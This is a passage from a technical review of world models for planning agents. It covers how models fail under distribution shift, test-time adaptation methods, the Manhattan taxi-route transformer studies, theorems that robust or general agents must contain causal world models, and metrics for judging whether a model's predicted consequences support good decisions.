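| Task | Stays the same | Change | Goes wrong if the model lacks something the new reward depends on |

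Faded paint on the bridge doesn't change which route is best. The model fails if its encoder represents the faded bridge as something else, such as a gap in the road. Latent prediction error may not reveal this mistake, because if the encoder represents the bridge as a gap in two successive images, a prediction that the gap will still be there has no error.

Wear on the bridge does increase prediction error. If the bridge now fails under 10% of light loads, a trip across it with a light load has an expected value of $0.9\times10+0.1\times(-100)=-1$, while the model still predicts 10. One in ten of the model's predictions for these trips is wrong, and the robot loses an average of 7 per trip compared with the detour.

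Suppose instead that a tunnel opens that gives a reward of 12, but the model still predicts a blocked road there. With a light load, the robot keeps taking the bridge and gets 2 less reward per trip than it could, with no prediction error. A test of consequences would find the tunnel only if it included actions the agent would not choose.

A change can also raise the error without doing harm, as a new toll of 1 on every route would.

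Prediction error does not reveal a change in the task, such as the depot's penalty for announcing the wrong lamp colour. To detect the change, someone has to compute values under the new reward and compare them with what the agent earns.

### New colours and shapes on a pushing task

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) measures both prediction error and planning success on the block-pushing task PushT. The models learned from recordings of an expert. In each test, the start and goal images came from the same recording, 25 steps apart, and the agent had 50 steps to reach the goal. Under conditions like those in training, LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time, PLDM 78%, and DINO-WM 92%, using a frozen encoder pretrained on other images.

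They then drew the starts and goals from four sources, each further from the training conditions:

1. expert recordings used in training
2. expert recordings held out from training
3. recordings of random actions
4. recordings of random actions with changed colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds

At each level, they ran 256 trajectories with LeWorldModel and with PLDM and plotted the prediction error separately for successful and failed plans. The error rose from level to level, but within each level the error distributions for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a low error did not mean that the plan would work.

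Another experiment changed one factor at a time, using recordings of random actions throughout:

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Size of the agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
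| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The top row already shows a large drop from the training-like conditions, before any change in appearance. DINO-WM fell from 92% to 20% only because the starts and goals came from random movement. Its small further losses from new colours are therefore little evidence of how robust it is.

Changing only the colour made most of the other two models' plans fail, although colour has no effect on how the block moves. LeWorldModel still worked with white and green backgrounds but mostly failed with red, blue and purple ones. The marker for the block's target position is green, and Maes and colleagues suspect that the model relies on particular colour contrasts rather than the geometry of the task. The rows for size and shape are harder to interpret because a differently shaped block also responds differently to a push.

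Maes and colleagues conclude that plans fail mainly because inputs are unfamiliar, not because the prediction error is large. The overlap supports part of this conclusion, since total error within a level is a poor guide to which plans will fail. But error rises across levels as conditions become less familiar, so it still signals that something has changed. Separating the two causes would require an experiment that held the error fixed while varying how familiar the input was, and none did this. Familiar inputs don't guarantee success either, since PLDM failed 22% of the time under training-like conditions.

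Prediction error could also be the cause even if the total error doesn't reflect it. Min and colleagues found that error shared by all candidate actions can be large without affecting their ranking. A new background might add a lot of this shared error, while a much smaller error in the block's predicted position ruins the plan. The plots can't distinguish this from an encoding error, which may add no prediction error.

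Other evidence does point to the encoder. *Before We Adapt* (2026) examined the latent states of TD-MPC across rooms and found that training a latent representation does not automatically make it independent of the physical surroundings. Results were better when the inputs were distances, which already leave out much of the irrelevant variation.

### Adapting for prediction or for planning

A model can keep learning after deployment, and then someone has to decide what it should learn. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, compared two answers within the same loop:

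1. Plan with the current model and execute the first part of the best plan.
2. Store the observed transition in a buffer that holds the latest five.
3. Adjust part of the model with one gradient step.
4. Plan again, at most 30 times, and restore the original model after the task.

An existing method, AdaJEPA, uses the gradient step to reduce prediction error on the buffer. The new method, OpTTA, minimises

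$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}$ is the average distance to the goal that the model predicts for the planner's candidate plans. The gradient step changes the model and leaves the plans alone, so this term makes the model more optimistic about reaching the goal. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and grows until the two terms pull on the model about equally.

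Deliberate optimism can help in the tunnel example, even though it seems to invite model exploitation. A robot that never enters the tunnel has no prediction error to learn from, so AdaJEPA would leave the wrong prediction in place. Optimism favours a model in which the tunnel is open, so the robot tries it and either earns more reward or collects the data that correct the model. This risk is reasonable when a failed attempt wastes a few seconds in a simulator, but not when it destroys a bridge.

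The tests covered seven visual corruptions (blur, speckle noise, darkening, gamma, hue, contrast and shifting the image), along with new object colours, new shapes, and changes in mass and damping. These are the success rates when only the part that predicts the next latent state could adapt:

| Shift and task | Model | No adaptation | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, PushT | LeWorldModel | 58.5% | 62.4% | 68.5% |
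| Visual, Reacher | LeWorldModel | 52.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| Visual, TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| Visual, PushT | Temporal Straightening | 47.8% | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Visual, PushT | DINO-WM | 45.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Colours, PushT | Temporal Straightening | 38.1% | 40.8% | 55.2% |
| Shapes, PushObj | Temporal Straightening | 34.7% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| Mass and damping, mazes | Temporal Straightening | 85.6% | 87.6% | 89.2% |

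On average, AdaJEPA added 6.9 points and OpTTA added 13.5. Also adapting the encoder hardly changed these gains. Both methods made results worse on TwoRoom, and Mete and colleagues do not explain why.

OpTTA's advantage over AdaJEPA did not come from better predictions of the agent's own transitions, since its error on them was not consistently lower. On Reacher, OpTTA more accurately predicted a route to the goal that the agent had never taken, but on PushT the two methods were similar. In one Reacher test condition, reversing the sign of the planning term, which makes the model pessimistic, gave a success rate of 60.7%, compared with AdaJEPA's 70.7%. Making the model optimistic about only the best plan also did worse than AdaJEPA in that condition, perhaps because it reinforces a plan that the planner already prefers.

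It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from correcting for distribution shift. With no shift, OpTTA raised the success of Temporal Straightening on PushT from 68.4% to 91.6%. That gain of 23.2 points is nearly as large as the 26.1 points under visual corruptions, so much of the benefit may come from fixing weaknesses the model already had. The evidence on dynamics is also limited to two changes in mazes where the unadapted model already did well, and to the new shapes, where learning from observed transitions alone achieved most of the gain.

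### Changing an environment after exploration

Many tests evaluate an agent in the same environment it explored, so a good score may reflect memory of that environment. Sinha's *MapShift* describes a benchmark that separates memory from the ability to revise a map. The agent first explores an environment without any reward. The benchmark then changes one aspect of the environment: distances, the connections between places, the dynamics, or the meaning of what is there. The agent receives its planning, inference and adaptation tasks only after this change.

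The size of the error from testing in an unchanged environment depends on what changes. When connections between places changed, updating beliefs gave an advantage of 0.304 on the benchmark's scale, but a test in the original environment measured only 0.102. For changes of meaning, the advantage was 0.724, and the original environment again gave 0.102. Some planning comparisons ranked the agents in the opposite order. These numbers come from a deterministic diagnostic of the benchmark, so they show how much an ordinary test can miss, but they don't measure how trained world models perform under these changes.

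### Taxi routes and detours

A closed road forces a driver to continue from places that lie on no sensible route. In an influential early test of this, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on Manhattan taxi directions alone. Each sequence gives a taxi's origin, its destination and then each turn. The researchers could check every turn against the real map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

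Nearly 100% of the models' next turns were legal, but such a score can be almost meaningless. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A model that picks one of the seven columns at random encodes nothing about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full. Two boards may differ only in which moves are legal hundreds of moves later, so testing only the next move cannot distinguish them.

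They therefore proposed two tests that use longer continuations. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%.

- *Compression* checks whether the model merges histories that reach the same state. Take two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination. Whatever is legal after one is legal after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both.
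- *Distinction* checks whether the model keeps different states apart. Take two routes that end in different states. Some continuations are legal after one route but not the other, and the model should accept them only where they are legal. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

For the detours, the researchers overrode the model's choice at random moments with another legal turn, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

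| Training routes | Compression | Distinction, precision / recall | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The models trained on efficient routes were nearly perfect until the taxi made a bad turn. Their training data contain almost no examples of recovering from one. The model trained on random walks was far more robust, but when the researchers forced it to take its lowest-probability option at 75% of turns, only 51% of its routes were valid. Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the models had come close to recovering the street map.

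*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) later qualified that conclusion. It compares four training objectives on the same random walks, with six training passes instead of one. All four models scored 100% on legal next turns. The model with ordinary next-turn training had a compression score of 0.65 and produced valid routes 85% of the time under random detours. Also training the model to predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. But a model trained with another objective had a compression score of only 0.32 and still reached 87%, so compression does not reliably rank models by how well they handle detours.

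Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk model from 2024. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the network's activations at least 90% of the time. The network also used this information. When they edited the activations to encode a different intersection, the next turn usually suited that intersection.

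They traced the failures to the model losing track of the taxi's position in unusual situations. Repeated forced turns leave the taxi far from its goal late in a ride, which is true of only about 0.1% of states under normal conditions. In these states, the model's internal signal for the current intersection weakens, and signals for other intersections interfere with it. The same problem affected the compression test. The model correctly placed both routes at the shared intersection in all 146 pairs they inspected, but 94 pairs still failed the test because of errors later, during the continuation.

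Strengthening the correct position signal raised success on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports the diagnosis, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed. A failed ride is equally bad for the passenger whether or not the model has a good map, but the remedy differs. A model with a good map would need more training on unusual situations rather than on the streets themselves. The original conclusion still holds for the models trained on shortest paths, whose positions were readable at that standard for only 12.7% of intersections, or 17.1% with varied street lengths.

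### Models specialised to one reward

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a follow-up to the taxi study, tests whether a model carries the structure of the world over to new tasks. It applies a trained model to many small synthetic datasets consistent with the real states and examines how the model extrapolates from each. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the paper found that sequence models tend to group states that allow the same next moves. This grouping is harmless for predicting legal moves, but it can hurt performance on a task that requires telling those states apart.

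Training on values creates a stronger form of the same risk. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for returning to its dock, and two storage rooms are each three steps from it. With $\gamma=0.9$, both rooms are worth $0.9^3\times10=7.29$. A model can represent both rooms with one internal state and still predict every value exactly. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes this kind of ambiguity as an obstacle to reusing learned values for new tasks.

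Then the robot gets a new task, which pays 10 for reaching a shelf. One room is next to the shelf and worth 10, and the other is six steps away and worth $0.9^6\times10=5.31$. Any value computed from the shared internal state is the same for both rooms. At least one of the two estimates must be off by half the gap or more:

$$\tfrac12\,\big|V_{\text{new}}(s_1)-V_{\text{new}}(s_2)\big|=\tfrac12\,(10-5.31)\approx2.3.$$

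Retraining the value function on top of the old encoder cannot fix this, because the encoder no longer records which room the robot is in.

*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested how well two learned representations transfer to a new task in small gridworlds. One learned to predict the values of the best policy in task A, and the other learned to predict future rewards. When reused in task B, the value-predicting representation led to a suboptimal policy in almost all cases, however much new data the agent had. The reward-predicting representation often led to an optimal policy with little data.

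Results from larger systems are less clear. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested it on new levels, where the layout and appearance change but the goal stays much the same. With 30 million frames of training, MuZero did better than earlier leading methods did with 200 million, and extra losses for predicting observations or latent states improved it further. Planning and the extra losses helped less on new robot-arm tasks after training on 45 others. The extra losses train the model to keep details that the reward ignores, so they should have helped more if missing information were the whole problem.

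High reward on the training tasks does not show that a model has learned dynamics accurate enough to reuse on a new task. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) analysed one large TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 control tasks. On several of them, including most of those with a walking figure, the agent earned close to the maximum reward even though the latent dynamics scored close to zero for accuracy over 30 steps. The analysis did not test transfer, but dynamics this inaccurate would be of little use on a new task.

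The reward can also change during training. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), a robot learns its reward from demonstrations, and this reward changes quickly at the start of training. When the researchers also trained the encoder on the reward and value losses, the latent states collapsed in four of five runs, and the number of successes fell by more than half. Training the encoder without those losses avoided the problem.

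Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, use a model that reconstructs observations from the full latent state but makes the reward depend only on a set of symbolic variables. Given a new reward over the same variables, the agent can plan without further experience. It cannot do this if the new reward depends on anything outside the set, so the designer has to anticipate what future tasks might involve.

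Learning the dynamics without any reward avoids that choice but takes far more data. For small problems with known rewards, *World Action Planner* (2026) bounds planning error for all tasks at once, however many there are. The bound becomes informative only after roughly $H^3|S|^2|A|$ episodes of exploration, where $H$ is the episode length. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, that is about 40 million episodes. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) addresses how to direct such exploration when both the task and the environment are unknown. It proves that keeping worst-case regret low then amounts to keeping the model's largest expected error across environments low. Its method, WAKER, chooses environments to explore by their estimated model error.

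## What success under many shifts requires of a model

A model can be wrong about many things and still lead to good choices in one environment. Each change the agent faces can turn a harmless error into one that leads to bad choices, so an agent that keeps choosing well across enough changes may need an accurate model. Several theorems address this idea by assuming that an agent succeeds and deriving what it must know.

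### The good regulator theorem

An early version of this idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat.

The standard objection is that the proof supports a much weaker claim than the title. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that Conant and Ashby let the regulator see the system's exact state, then prove that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. "Model" here means only that the response is a function of the state, so a wedge that holds a door shut would qualify, because it does the same thing however the wind blows.

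Later authors mostly accept the objection. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a new version of the theorem in which every good regulator has a model, but that model is an observer's interpretation of the system and may be trivial. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the original theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

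Wentworth repairs the theorem by giving the regulator more than one possible task. The regulator receives some information, stores a summary of it, and only then learns which task it faces. Suppose any two different beliefs about the system call for different actions in at least one task. If the regulator acts optimally and stores as little as possible, its summary must then be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states given the first information, because it doesn't know which task is coming.

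### Robustness to a changing environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, vary the environment instead and keep the task fixed. They describe the environment as a *causal Bayesian network*. This is a set of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The probability of a complete situation is the product

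$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid \text{direct causes of } v_i).$$

A shift replaces one or more of these factors and leaves the others unchanged. Richens and Everitt use *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value, such as fixing it, flipping it or adding a constant. A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions at random, with stated probabilities.

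The agent learns which shift has occurred, makes one decision, and receives a *utility*, a number that plays the role of the reward. Its regret $\delta$ is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the shifted environment. Two conditions apply: the decision must not affect the variables that determine the utility, and the best policy must depend on the probabilities in the environment. The paper then proves three theorems:

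1. If the agent's policy is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the arrows and probabilities for all variables that influence utility.
2. If the regret is small but not zero, the policies determine an approximate causal model. For small $\delta$, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$.
3. In the other direction, an agent with an approximate causal model can find policies with low regret. For small errors, the regret grows in proportion to the error in the model.

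The third theorem, like the simulation lemma, shows that an accurate model yields good plans. The first two are surprising because they show that an accurate model can be derived from good decisions.

### How a change of route reveals a probability

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's best decision switches. In the depot example, suppose loads are light and the bridge fails when it is icy. Frost occurs on half of all nights, and ice forms on the bridge after 40% of frosty nights and never otherwise. The robot sees neither frost nor ice. An outside tester knows the reward for each route with and without ice, but not how likely ice is.

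Without ice, the bridge pays 4 more than the detour. With ice, it pays 106 less. If ice has probability $p$, the bridge's average advantage is

$$4(1-p)-106p=4-110p.$$

To find the probability $p$ of ice after frost, the tester announces a mixture in which frost occurs on a share $q$ of days and a crew keeps the bridge clear on the others. The chance of ice is then $qp$, so the bridge's advantage over the detour is $4-110qp$. An optimal robot switches from the bridge to the detour when this advantage reaches zero. If it switches at $q=1/11$, then $p=4/(110q)=0.4$.

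Two more mixtures reveal the rest of the network:

| Condition on a share $q$ of days | Condition on the other days | Robot switches at | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | Bridge kept clear | $q=9.1\%$ | Ice follows 40% of frosty nights |
| No frost | Ice put on the bridge | $q=96.4\%$ | Ice never forms without frost |
| Normal weather | Bridge kept clear | $q=18.2\%$ | Ice forms on 20% of days, so half of all nights are frosty |

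The first two rows also show which way the arrow points. Setting the frost changes the chance of ice, so frost causes ice. Because the network has no loops, ice cannot also cause frost.

The robot could not have learned this from a log of frost and ice. A reversed model, in which ice causes frost, fits the same log perfectly if it assigns ice to 20% of days, and frost to every icy day and 37.5% of the others. If heaters then keep all frost away, the reversed model still predicts an average reward of −12 for the bridge, because in that model removing frost has no effect on ice. A robot using it takes the detour and loses 4 per trip.

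For longer chains of causes, the proof works backwards from the utility. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that the agent must know how the direct causes affect utility, then how their own causes affect them, and so on up the chain.

### When the agent makes mistakes

If the robot is allowed a regret (loss) of up to $\delta$ per trip, it can switch anywhere that the two routes differ by at most $\delta$, so the switching point no longer gives an exact value of $p$. For the first mixture, the tester's estimate of $p$ lies between $0.4\times4/(4+\delta)$ and $0.4\times4/(4-\delta)$. This range is 0.39 to 0.41 with $\delta=0.1$. With $\delta=1$, it is 0.32 to 0.53, even though a loss of 1 is less than 1% of the range of possible pay.

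The third theorem is the same calculation in reverse. A robot that believes $p$ is 0.42 switches slightly too early and loses at most 0.19 per trip in this family of mixtures. If it believes $p$ is 0.44, it loses at most 0.36.

The method also misses causes whose effects are small compared with the regret. The tester can add an arrow only when the possible ranges for two settings of the cause don't overlap, so the method never adds a false arrow.

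Richens and Everitt simulated the recovery on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each environment had a decision with two options and two hidden binary variables, with an arrow between the variables pointing in a random direction. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse option stayed within the allowed regret. When the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options, the algorithm still found the arrow's direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

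This is encouraging, but the test was easy in several ways. The algorithm was given the variables and how they determined utility, and it had to choose between only two graphs. The agent was also a formula with errors added, so the simulation tests the recovery method but not whether trained agents are robust enough for it to work.

### How far the result reaches

The condition that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most agents that would use a world model. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose lane changes affect how other drivers behave. Richens and Everitt expected their proof to extend to such cases. Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that it does in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), and they apply the result to sequential tasks in which the agent sees only part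 of the state.

The agent also knows which shift has occurred, which is rare outside a test. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the result stronger. An agent that copes without the information could also cope with it, by ignoring it, so coping without it requires at least the same knowledge.

The reply is correct, but an agent without the information may be unable to meet the regret bound. At the depot, a robot that cannot see frost or ice and is not told about them has to use one rule for all conditions. Whatever mix of routes it chooses, it loses at least 3.85 per trip either when the bridge is always icy or when it is always clear. The theorem then does not apply. An agent that can observe something may do better by inferring the shift. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) has the agent track probabilities for both the current state and the shift that may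 have occurred. It proves that the value function then keeps the shape that standard planning methods for partly observed problems rely on.

There are too many possible shifts to test an agent on all of them. A variable with two values has four local interventions, counting the one that leaves it alone, so ten such variables have $4^{10}$ combinations of interventions, or about a million, even without counting mixtures of them.

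A smaller set of shifts leaves more room for error in the model. If the robot has to cope only with changes in how often frost occurs, it needs a single number, the frost frequency of 1 in 11 at which the detour becomes better. A model in which ice follows 20% of frosty nights and 2% of other nights has the same switching point as the true model. A robot using it would choose perfectly under every change in frost frequency, even though both probabilities are wrong. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still requires some causal knowledge, though less of it.

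In a few finely tuned environments, even optimal behaviour under every mixture does not determine the model. One example is an environment where a variable changes how much the reward varies but not its average. An agent that maximises average reward can ignore that variable, so its decisions contain no information about the variable.

Someone may be able to recover information from an agent's behaviour even if the agent does not store that information as a model. The robot could pass all three tests in the table with a list of switching points and no probability of ice in its memory. The list contains the same information as the causal model, but the theorem does not imply that the robot plans with a model or that an engineer would find one by inspecting its network.

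The theorem does limit what training can achieve, whatever form the knowledge takes. If the training data fit a false causal model as well as the true one, no algorithm can use those data alone to guarantee low regret under all these shifts. The log of the driver who avoided the icy bridge is an example, because it contains no record of ice.

### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Its agent observes the full state and takes a sequence of actions that affect later states. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ if its chance of success on every goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

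The proof again relies on finding where the agent switches between two options. Suppose pushing a certain door opens it 70% of the time. The agent must use its first action to bet that the door will open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times in the ten pushes it must then make. An optimal agent bets on "more than $r$" when $r$ is 6 or less and on "at most $r$" when $r$ is 7 or more. This switch implies that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more pushes would narrow the range.

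The general bound for the probability $P$ of any transition is

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With a failure rate of 10%, it gives these limits:

| True probability | Largest error, goals of 51 steps | Largest error, goals of 501 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

An agent that fails much more often must still know a lot if its goals are long enough. At a 90% failure rate, goals about nine times as long give the same limits. The bound is weak for rare transitions. If a bridge collapses 1% of the time, an agent that handles 51-step goals well may still have a model in which it never collapses. The bound depends on how likely a transition is, not on how serious its consequences are, so it gives little protection against the rare, serious events that decided the outcome at the depot.

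The paper proves that when goals concern only the next state, an agent's behaviour gives no information about the size of the probabilities. The agent can choose optimally by knowing which action is most likely to work, whether that action works 90% of the time or 10%. It can therefore choose correctly with very wrong probability estimates until it has to combine several steps.

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low and fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

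They conclude that no training method can produce such a general agent without the agent learning how the world works. This follows for finite, unchanging environments in which every state remains reachable, which excludes accidents that can't be undone, such as the permanent loss of a bridge.

### Random choices, averages and hidden states

The 2025 proof covers only agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided that the failure rate is below one half. This limit makes sense for the paired bets, because an agent can reach a failure rate of one half there without knowing anything. One of the two bets always wins, so an agent that flips a coin succeeds half the time, which is at least half of the best possible rate.

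*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst case with an average over test goals, which is closer to how people evaluate agents, though its conclusion is also weaker. One part of the error bound shrinks as the goals get longer, but another part is always at least as large as the average regret, so longer goals alone can't bring the bound to zero. The bound is also on the average error over transitions, so it can hide a large error about one action in one state, just as an average test score can.

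Hidden states limit what behaviour can reveal. Nayebi notes that two different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations on every goal of limited length, so an agent has no reason to tell them apart. But low regret does require a memory that separates histories with clearly different futures on the tests. Goyal and Yadav similarly show in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* that if a tester can restart the environment, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

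None of these results implies that an agent with a good model will act well. The taxi model trained on random walks encoded a nearly complete street map and still got lost after repeated forced detours. Richens and Everitt's third theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent always computes the best decision from its model.

### Accuracy about the causes of utility

The two lines of work require different knowledge because they vary different things:

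| | Shifting environments (2024) | Many goals (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The utility function | The environment |
| What behaviour determines | The causal model of everything that influences utility | The probability of each next state |
| What it can leave open | Variables that don't influence utility | Causal links between variables that change in the same step |

Richens and colleagues infer that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. For example, if frost and ice always change in the same time step, an agent that knows how often each combination follows each action can plan for any goal. It doesn't need to know which causes the other until someone changes one from outside.

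So for a fixed utility function, both standards end up requiring accuracy about the causes of utility. In the depot example, model A ignores the danger of heavy loads, and model B is wrong about the lamp. If the robot has to do well for every possible share of heavy loads, A fails badly because it loses 106 per trip when all loads are heavy, while B has zero regret at every share. A model that succeeds under all these shifts therefore can't make A's error about the bridge, but it can still be wrong about the lamp.

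"Causes of utility" has to include whatever the agent observes before it decides, because those observations influence its decision, which influences the utility. Suppose the bridge had a warning light that comes on when ice forms. The light has no effect on the bridge, but a robot that relies on the light must model how it works to choose well when the light breaks.

A wider range of tasks adds to the causes a model must represent, as the penalty for wrong announcements added the lamp. In the 2025 setting, goals can refer to any part of the state, so an agent that can achieve all of them has to predict the lamp as well. Similarly, the class of value-equivalent models shrinks as the designer adds policies and functions. Nayebi points out that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Choosing well requires accuracy about everything observable only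 when the tasks and shifts together make all of it matter.

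## Measuring whether a model gets consequences right

The theorems about capable agents cover whole families of tasks and shifts. A practical test can include only a few of each, so its designers have to choose which ones before measuring anything.

### Declaring what the model is for

Yu and colleagues propose starting with a *decision contract*, which specifies the tasks, policies, actions and horizon a model is meant to handle. It also specifies what people will use the model for, such as comparing finished policies, planning, training new policies or producing synthetic data. Finally, it lists the features that determine success, such as object positions and contacts.

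A contract for the depot robot could cover single trips with light and heavy loads, two actions (bridge and detour), and any policy that chooses a route based on the load's weight. The lamp is irrelevant under this contract. A test with only light loads would leave half of the contract unchecked.

The tester then needs policies to try. Yu and colleagues recommend four groups:

- the policies that collected the training data
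- fixed policies of weak, medium and strong ability
- policies that lead into situations rare in the data
- policies that an optimiser produced by using the model

Only the last group can reveal whether a planner exploits the model's errors.

### Values, rankings and improvements

Suppose four robot policies attempt the same task. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a policy's return $J$ is its success rate. Two models each estimate this rate by running every policy for the full episode on the model's own predictions.

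| | Real success | Model C's estimate | Model D's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 80% | 85% | 60% |
| Policy 2 | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Policy 3 | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Policy 4 | 20% | 30% | 0% |

The *full-horizon value error* is the average gap between estimated and real return over the $n$ policies:

$$\text{FVE}=\frac1n\sum_i\big|\hat J(\pi_i)-J(\pi_i)\big|$$

Model C's errors are 5, 10, 40 and 10 points, for an average of 16.25. Model D is 20 points too low every time, so it has the larger value error.

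*Pairwise ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order:

$$\text{PRA}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf{1}\Big[\big(\hat J(\pi_i)-\hat J(\pi_j)\big)\big(J(\pi_i)-J(\pi_j)\big)>0\Big]$$

Model C wrongly ranks policy 3 above policies 1 and 2. It gets the other four of the six pairs right, for an accuracy of 67%. Model D gets all six right.

*Mean maximum rank violation* measures how badly a ranking goes wrong. For each policy, it looks at the policies that are really worse and counts how many places above it the model puts the most overrated one:

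$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_i\;\max_{j:\,J(\pi_i)>J(\pi_j)}\big[\widehat{\text{rank}}(\pi_i)-\widehat{\text{rank}}(\pi_j)\big]_+$$

Rank 1 is the top place, and the plus sign turns negative differences into zero. Model C ranks the policies 3, 1, 2, 4 from best to worst. It places policy 1 one place and policy 2 two places below policy 3, which is actually worse than both. The other two policies have no violation, so the average is 3/4. Model D scores 0.

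Someone who uses model C to choose among the four policies picks policy 3 and gives up 30 points of success. Model D leads to the best choice despite its larger value error.

These measures compare policies that already exist. If an optimiser uses the model to produce a new policy $\hat\pi$, the tester can run that policy in the real environment and compute

$$\text{lift}=J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{base}}),\qquad \text{regret}=J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi),$$

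where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the policy before optimisation and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, or a strong reference if nobody knows the best one. Say the optimiser starts from policy 1 and finds a new policy that model D rates at 95% but that really succeeds 70% of the time. The lift is −10 points, the regret against a reference policy with 90% success is 20, and the exploitability gap is 25. A model can therefore rank every existing policy correctly and still make things worse when an optimiser searches it for new ones.

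### Eight levels of evidence

Yu and colleagues arrange the tests they found in the literature on a ladder, with stronger evidence for decision-making at higher levels:

| Level | What the test checks | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Visual plausibility | The output looks like a real image or video | Fréchet video distance, human preference |
| 1. Logged-future prediction | The prediction matches held-out recordings | Squared error, PSNR |
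| 2. Semantic alignment | The prediction fits the instruction and the scene | Ratings by a vision-language model |
| 3. Physical plausibility | Objects persist, collide and fall as they should | Physics questions, depth consistency |
| 4. Action effects | Changing the action changes the outcome correctly | Interventional prediction error |
| 5. Outcomes and values | Predicted rewards and success rates are right | Value error, calibration |
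| 6. Policy ranking | The model orders policies as reality does | Ranking accuracy, rank violation |
| 7. Better decisions | Using the model improves what the agent does | Lift, regret, exploitability gap |

The order is only approximate, because the ladder combines several distinctions, such as open-loop versus closed-loop tests. A model can also do well at a high level without passing the lower ones. MuZero plans well, but it predicts no images, so it has no score for visual plausibility.

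Averaging all the levels would let attractive video make up for wrong consequences. If a leaderboard needs a single number, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the score by pass-or-fail gates:

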